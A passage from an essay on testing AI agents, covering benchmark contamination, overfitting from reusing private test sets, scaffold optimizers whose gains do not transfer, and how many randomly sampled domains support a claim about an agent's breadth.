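A domain stops being held out once developers can prepare for it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but interprets them only as saturation of the public set. Two of the models were released after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games.

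Keeping the test tasks private helps, but even a private test becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 100 private tasks, and each version's true success rate is 80%. The best score will be about 87% by luck alone.

Automatic tuning can also produce gains that don't hold beyond the original tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that improve an agent's scaffold, first on one set of tasks and then after new tasks arrived. One of them, GEPA, greatly improved performance on the first set, but its changes helped little or even hurt performance on the new tasks.

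Testers therefore have to keep replacing their material. New samples are easy to produce when a program can generate them, as with the power-system problems. A new domain needs new experts, a new environment and new grading rules, so few organizations will be able to afford one for every release. An outside body could spread the cost by building several domains in secret and using one a year to test all the leading agents. Developers could then train on the domains already used.

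### No finite set of tests covers everything

An agent could pass tests in a hundred domains and fail in the next, so testing cannot prove that it can do every job. Testers can, however, support a claim about a definite list of domains by testing the agent on a random sample from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing such a list on official industry classifications and stating exactly where in it an agent has shown its ability, for example in ticket booking, within travel, within web tasks.

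Suppose testers draw eleven domains at random from a long list and the agent reaches the required success rate in all eleven. They can then say with 95% confidence that it would do so in at least 76% of the domains on the list. To raise that share to 95%, they would need to test 59 domains without a failure. Few companies could afford to build 59 new environments, but a large one could afford eleven, and even the 76% claim is much broader than most agent vendors have evidence for. A claim that an agent can handle every domain on the list takes less testing to disprove, since one clear failure is enough.
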